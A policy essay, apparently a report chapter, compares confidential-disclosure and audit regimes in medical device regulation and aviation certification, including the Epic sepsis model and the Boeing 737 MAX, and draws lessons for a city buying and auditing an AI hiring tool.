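The FDA's list of file types doesn't mention AI models, though a supplier's test results would seem to fit under study data. Suppose the city's vendor built its hiring tool on a large AI company's language model. The AI company could file a description of its training data, its tests for racial and sex bias, and the differences between versions. The vendor would get a letter naming one version of the model and one use, ranking job applicants. A competent reviewer would check the file alongside the vendor's own evidence, without the city learning what the file contained.

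Hiring tools have no regulator to hold the confidential file. An audit firm that several cities trust could hold it instead, and the AI company would then have to disclose its secrets only once. But the firm couldn't inspect the AI company without its consent or block the sale of a tool with an incomplete file. It could only report a scope limitation. The AI company would also have little reason to take part. Formlabs files its formula because its customers can't sell certain devices without FDA review, whereas a small hiring vendor can sell its tool without filing anything.

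Even with a regulator, a master file leaves the device maker responsible for a component it can't examine, and it doesn't guarantee supply of that component. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A permanent authorisation to refer to a file would not have kept the model running, so the vendor needs a separate contract term for continued access.

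### Europe's private assessors and the shared audit

The European Union has no equivalent of the FDA for most devices. Instead, a maker hires a notified body, an organisation (usually private) that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body. The body examines technical files, audits the maker's quality system at least once a year, and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Its staff have a legal duty of secrecy.

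The unannounced visits are largely a response to the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. It knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. Software has no warehouse to search, so the closest equivalent is to send test cases through the live system without telling the vendor, as the city's auditor could do with a dummy vacancy.

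In Europe, the maker chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as any vendor-funded audit. As a safeguard, national authorities monitor the notified bodies and can withdraw their designation. Brundage and colleagues want a similar safeguard for frontier AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The US is more cautious about delegating the decision. Private organisations review some submissions under the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*, but the agency makes the decision.

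European hospitals may see even less than American ones. The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of device, and most AI software belongs to neither. A hospital gets the instructions and can see that a certificate exists, but can't read the assessment behind it.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one recognised auditing organisation checks a device company's quality system against the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States in a single audit, which can reduce the need for separate inspections by each country. The audits follow a three-year cycle with a visit each year. Canada requires makers of most devices to take part, and the FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections.

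The five regulators in the programme share the evidence, but each still decides for itself whether the company may sell a device, and none has to accept another's view of whether the device works. If five cities shared one auditor for the same hiring tool, they would likewise share the evidence and decide separately. Hospitals do not benefit directly from the programme, because the reports go to the regulators and the company.

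### How much reaches hospitals

Researchers have repeatedly found large gaps in the FDA's public summaries. Of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients, respectively, whom the device classifies correctly). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic description of the study population for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%.

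There is some evidence of improvement. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites an earlier study of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, in which only 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity. The same study found no demographic data in 77.9% of summaries, well below 95.5%, so researchers evidently don't agree on what counts as reporting demographics. Small differences between such studies may therefore mean little.

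*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) compared 519 summaries with FUTURE-AI, a set of six principles for trustworthy medical AI, including fairness, robustness and explainability. No summary contained evidence on all six, and most of the evidence concerned technical performance. Devices the FDA cleared later did no better than earlier ones. So more summaries may mention race than before without the summaries as a whole becoming more informative.

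Hospitals won't find much more in published research. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 of them (14%) gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the product's results for that subgroup. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product whose published documents gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three did report results by scanner brand. One of these, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, with 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient depending on the brand. Most summaries wouldn't include these differences, which a hospital would want to know before buying.

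All these studies count what makers published. They can't show what the FDA saw, because a published summary may leave out results that were in the submission. If a summary doesn't mention women, the maker may have tested the device on women and found no problem, found one and told only the FDA, or never checked. A hospital can ask the maker what results for women, older patients and each racial group it gave the FDA. The maker can answer from its existing submission, so it can't cite the cost of new tests as a reason to refuse.

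In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices test performance in relevant subgroups, state known limitations in the labelling, and consider adding a model card to the public summary. But even final FDA guidance is not binding, and a maker may satisfy the law in another way. Public summaries have contained little detail for a decade, and that would not change much without a compulsory field for subgroup results.

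### The Epic sepsis model

Some medical AI reaches patients without FDA review. Epic, whose software holds the electronic records of many large US hospitals, offered them a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic treated the model as proprietary. In its own documentation, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

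Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked that figure at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays with what happened to the patients and found an AUROC of 0.63.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or two-thirds. The strongest argument for using the model is that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly, but staff would have had to respond to thousands of alerts to find them.

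Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. The study also covered only one health system, and results depend on how researchers define sepsis. But a customer that had relied on the documentation would have expected a much better tool, and Epic's objection supports testing the model locally. The researchers didn't need access to the model's internals because they had its scores and the patients' outcomes. The city lacks outcome data for the applicants it rejects.

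In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. A second Michigan study, in 2024, found that the original version did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of fault, so an auditor has to ask what the user already knew when the score appeared.

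The FDA said in 2022 guidance that software warning of sepsis is a medical device. It still does not review many other predictive tools in hospital records.

### The rise and fall of "source attributes"

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to fill that gap through disclosure. ONC certifies electronic record software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, so a condition of certification applies to nearly the whole market.

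From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and funded the tool, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the attributes included unsuitable uses and whether the tool used demographic data, all in plain language. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this disclosure to a nutrition label. It was the closest equivalent in US law to the list of inputs and training data that the city wants from its vendor.

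The label will have lasted almost exactly two years. ONC proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, along with the attributes. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In the final rule, published in October 2026, ONC kept 20 of the 34 criteria but still removed the attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule for Congress. A hospital should save the attributes of every predictive tool it uses before then.

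ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the labels. That is a good reason to keep them off doctors' screens but a poor reason to stop collecting the information, because its real readers, as some public comments pointed out, are the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. A large majority of the comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. The government also expects savings of $1.55 billion, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives that figure for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

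ONC also argued that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care cover safety. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision tool uses factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. From 28 December, vendors will no longer have to give hospitals this information, although hospitals will still have to find it out. A hospital can ask for the 31 attributes in its contract with the vendor, and a large hospital group will probably get them.

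### What other buyers can copy

The 31 attributes would work for hiring tools with few changes, and the city could attach them to its tender as a form. The record of the FDA's summaries suggests that the form should have a separate field for each group of applicants, and that the vendor should have to enter either a result or "not tested" in each one. If the vendor can leave a field out, nobody can tell a good result from a missing one.

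A change plan also transfers well, because it lets the two sides agree on tests before an update instead of arguing after it. Fault reporting transfers well too, if the vendor sends each report to all its customers. Otherwise, five cities could each discover the same fault separately.

Buyers can also record how often people overrule the system. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to get them.

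The rest of this system depends on approval before sale. A maker answers the FDA's questions because it can't sell the device otherwise, and its suppliers file their secrets with the agency for the same reason. A city buying an AI tool has less leverage, because if it refuses to buy, it goes without the tool and the vendor loses only one small customer. Approval also has limits that a buyer could easily overlook. A 510(k) clearance means that a device is about as safe and effective as an older one, and the FDA can clear a device without publishing any results for women or for Black patients.

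A large purchasing programme could recreate some of the FDA's leverage. Most of the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari studied came through NASPO ValuePoint, and a vendor excluded from it would lose access to many governments at once. The programme could hold confidential files from vendors and their model suppliers, pay experts to review them, and list only the tools that passed the review. It would need a firm exemption from public records laws before any AI company would submit its files, and enough money to attract reviewers who could otherwise work for the vendors.

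## How aviation handles confidential information

Like the FDA, aviation regulators read a manufacturer's confidential records before a product goes into service. They lack the staff to check everything, so they let the manufacturer's own employees approve much of the work. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how badly this delegation can fail. Once an aircraft is flying, pilots, airlines and accident investigators share information about what goes wrong. This reporting system is probably the part of aviation most worth copying.

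### What the regulator reads before an aircraft flies

In the United States, a new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The maker and the agency agree on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and on the tests and analyses that will show the design meets each one. The maker carries out the tests and analyses, and the FAA decides whether the results are good enough. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the maker can apply for an amended certificate, and the review focuses on the changes.

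Airlines receive manuals and maintenance instructions but not the full design data. As with medical devices, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can withhold a manufacturer's confidential data when someone files a public records request. The passenger group FlyersRights sued for Boeing's technical submissions on its fix for the 737 MAX so that outside experts could check it. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the FAA withhold the submissions, even though its officials had publicly promised transparency.

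For software, makers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. The amount of evidence depends on the worst thing that a failure could cause:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
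| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become stricter. At level C, they must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also cover both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result. For example, if the software acts only when two sensors both read high, the level A tests must show that each sensor's reading can change whether the software acts.

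DO-178C also requires traceability. The maker links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and can follow these links in both directions. A reviewer can then find untested requirements and code that isn't linked to any requirement.

The FAA, or somebody acting for it, typically reviews the work after planning, during development, during testing and at the end. The maker submits its plan, a list of the exact software versions and a final summary. Most other records stay on the maker's premises, where reviewers can inspect them without the regulator holding copies. At the planning stage, for example, a letter from Boeing (2022) accompanied revision C of the plan for the 737's flight control computer, a copy with the changes marked, and a spreadsheet of FAA and EASA comments with Boeing's responses.

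If a supplier writes the software, the aircraft maker passes these duties down by contract but remains responsible for the result. The FAA can also inspect the supplier. This arrangement is stronger than an ordinary flow-down term because the maker can't get its certificate if the supplier's evidence is missing.

Regulators need these records because testing alone can't establish the safety they require. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual limit for critical aircraft systems as one failure in a billion hours of use. If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. The city's main question is easier to answer, because selection and rejection are common enough to count.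 Aviation's example is more useful to the city for rare faults, such as a tool that loses part of a CV in an unusual format.

### How much of its own work Boeing approved

The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and a programme it adopted in 2005 gave them more control. Under this programme, Boeing employees called authorised representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, according to an international panel cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

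Delegation has a reasonable purpose. A company's engineers know its product better than any outsider, and the FAA is supposed to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019, "This is not self-certification," according to Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*. Under the same system, US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

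Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX, but this misdescribes the figure. It apparently comes from a New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* (2019), in which an unnamed FAA official said that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. That is a share of the company's work, not of any aircraft's parts, and the FAA had already certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

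The House committee gives better figures for this aircraft, taken from the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification activities (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. High shares were also normal, as four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. But these percentages give a minor fitting the same weight as a flight control system, so an auditor would learn more from a list of the dangerous items that the manufacturer itself had approved.

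### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

One of those items was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

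Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development. It could originally move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speeds. The later version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees and could act at low speeds too. Knowledge of this change was patchy:

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| FAA flight test staff | They knew of the change |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They told the inspector general that they did not |
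| FAA staff who approved the level of pilot training | They said the same |
| Airline pilots | Their required training did not cover an MCAS activation |

The first three rows come from the inspector general's 2020 timeline, as reported in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA concentrated on other things, such as the larger engines. The agency did not receive Boeing's formal risk assessments of MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said this timing wasn't unusual.

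According to AIN, Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS. The Bend Bulletin adds that FAA rules did not require a formal review of the new version. But when Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

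Delegation made these gaps harder to close. The FAA at first reviewed the system safety documents on MCAS itself, then delegated that review to Boeing. After that, Boeing no longer had to share the details with FAA engineers. The House committee found that in several cases, authorised representatives knew of a safety problem with the aircraft and raised it inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because they were not required to. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

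But delegation wasn't the only cause, because some FAA staff knew about the more powerful MCAS. The agency conceded that it had communicated poorly, both internally and with Boeing. A 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. An audit that checked only for compliance with that process would therefore have passed the aircraft.

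The most useful lesson for a buyer is that a rule that scales evidence to harm depends on an accurate estimate of the harm. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. The company's analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic, so the engineers let the system depend on one sensor. Boeing made this estimate itself, and it wanted to finish the aircraft quickly and avoid expensive pilot training.

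### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour that underlie a critical new design feature before delegating its approval. The FAA must also approve each authorised representative individually, and manufacturers may not interfere with representatives' work. The act extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

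The FAA had already kept more of the work for itself when it reviewed the repaired 737 MAX, according to HSToday, but Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. An auditor who runs the tests can still get an unreliable result if the vendor coaches the participants or chooses the conditions.

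In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made its representatives more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through pay. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), which covered the building of aircraft rather than their design, found the processes ineffective. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

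In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the airworthiness certificates that every finished 737 MAX and 787 needs before delivery. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing staff alternated weeks doing the final checks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). The FAA restored Boeing's authority after saying that the two groups' findings were similar. The decision doesn't let Boeing approve its own designs.

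Taking turns is a sensible way to test whether a company's own checks can be trusted. The city could improve on this, because its auditor and the vendor can both calculate selection rates from the same records. If their results match for several months, the auditor could switch to occasional spot checks.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a hill on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

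Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in the US can report mistakes and hazards in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA staff read each report and may phone the writer for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish many of the anonymous reports in a database.

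Pilots have self-interested reasons to report. Under FAA policy, someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the agency learns of the violation from another source. The policy doesn't cover accidents, crimes, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Pilots also have their own safety to protect, since an unreported hazard could later kill them.

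Voluntary reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people choose what to report. The FAA and airlines created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 to help measure how common problems are. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, manages a pool of the airlines' flight-recorder data and employee safety reports. An airline can compare its record with the combined results but can't inspect a named competitor's. The members have agreed to use the pool for safety, not punishment.

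Collecting safety data doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within about 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near that airport. They found these in existing records, which the FAA could have analyzed before the collision.

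Under Part 193 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA can promise not to release safety information that a company or person volunteers. It must first designate the programme and conclude that this protection encourages people to share. The FAA can still publish anonymous summaries, act to correct a danger, help a criminal investigation or obey a court order.

Part 193 restricts what the FAA may release, but a court can order an airline to hand over its own copy of the information. One federal court recognised a limited privilege for pilots' reports to their airline after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to do so after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. An employee who reports a fault is therefore well protected from the regulator but has less certain protection from a lawsuit.

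### Who publishes after a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aviation accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise both the FAA and the aircraft's manufacturer. Because the NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft, it invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to take part as "parties". They supply engineers and records and help establish the facts, but may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

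The parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes and publishes the final report itself and usually releases much of the evidence. It can publish a trade secret if public safety requires it, after notifying the owner and considering the owner's comments. To keep the investigation separate from questions of blame, US law bars using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages but allows the use of its factual records.

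A manufacturer that breaks the rules can lose its privileges. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing gave journalists unreleased information about the investigation, and the NTSB cut off its access to the evidence that investigators were gathering. The outside researchers at OpenAI had no way to penalise the company for withholding something, other than to report that it had done so.

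### How regulators propose to certify machine learning

DO-178C is based on engineers writing down what the software should do and then writing code that does it. A neural network learns from examples, so no specific line of code recognises a runway. Raji, Smart and colleagues note that AI researchers often struggle to trace where a large dataset came from or to interpret a model's weights. The usual measures of test coverage don't help much either, because processing a single image can run almost every line of the network's code.

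Under EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, the developer traces requirements to data as well as to code. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as weather, lighting and types of runway. It then shows that the training data covers those conditions, keeps separate data for the final test, and measures how well the model performs on cases it hasn't seen. It must also monitor the system in service. EASA's guidance has so far dealt with models that stop learning before approval, so the model used in flight is the same one that was approved.

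In November 2025 EASA turned this guidance into its first formal proposal for detailed rules, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, which are much harder to certify.

This approach would suit the city's tool well. The vendor would have to list the jobs, CV formats and types of qualification the tool is meant to handle, and show that each appears in the training and test data. If the data included no foreign qualifications, the auditor would know about the gap without running any tests.

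*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes applying aviation's whole approval process to frontier AI. A developer would need permission before training a very large model, would agree on requirements and tests with a regulator during training, and could release the model only after it passed. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for each one. Aviation's requirements developed over decades, often after crashes.

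### What an AI buyer can copy

Without any new law, the city can require more evidence for tools that could do more harm, but the city should be the one to rate that harm. An interview scheduler needs little more than a check that it works, while a tool that ranks applicants needs a full audit. The vendor can comment on the rating but shouldn't be able to lower it by promising that recruiters will catch any mistakes, since Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots.

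Staged reviews would work well with the kind of change plan the FDA authorises. The city's auditor would comment on the plan before the vendor retrains its tool, see the test results before release, and record the version number at the end. The parties should keep a log of comments and replies, as Boeing and the regulators did. A named person at the city also needs to read all of it, because the FAA had information about MCAS that never reached the right engineers.

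A confidential reporting system for hiring tools would be cheap to start. A university could accept reports from recruiters and vendors' engineers, remove the names and warn every buyer of the product. A recruiter might report that the tool drops work history from one CV format, or an engineer might report that the vendor shipped an update without its usual bias test. The city can promise not to discipline its own staff for honest mistakes they report, but it can't stop an applicant from suing, and its copies of the reports may be public records. Employers and vendors would probably share far more if legislators gave them protections like those in Part 193.

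Vendors and recruiters would still have weaker motives than airlines and pilots. One crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and pilots are on board when something goes wrong. A biased ranking does not harm the recruiter, and the vendor may never learn of it.

Aviation's system of approval before use would be hard to copy for hiring tools, even if they had a licensing authority. The 737 MAX took five years to certify, while a hiring vendor may change its software every week. Flight control software also has one main purpose, but a city might use the same hiring tool to rank clerks, bus drivers and librarians, with a different impact ratio for each.

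Bias is also harder to notice than a plane crash, even for the people it affects. The city's tool put 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women above the point where recruiters stopped reading. Equal treatment would have put about 14 more women above that point. None of the 64 women below it could tell whether she was one of those 14, so none had an incident to report.
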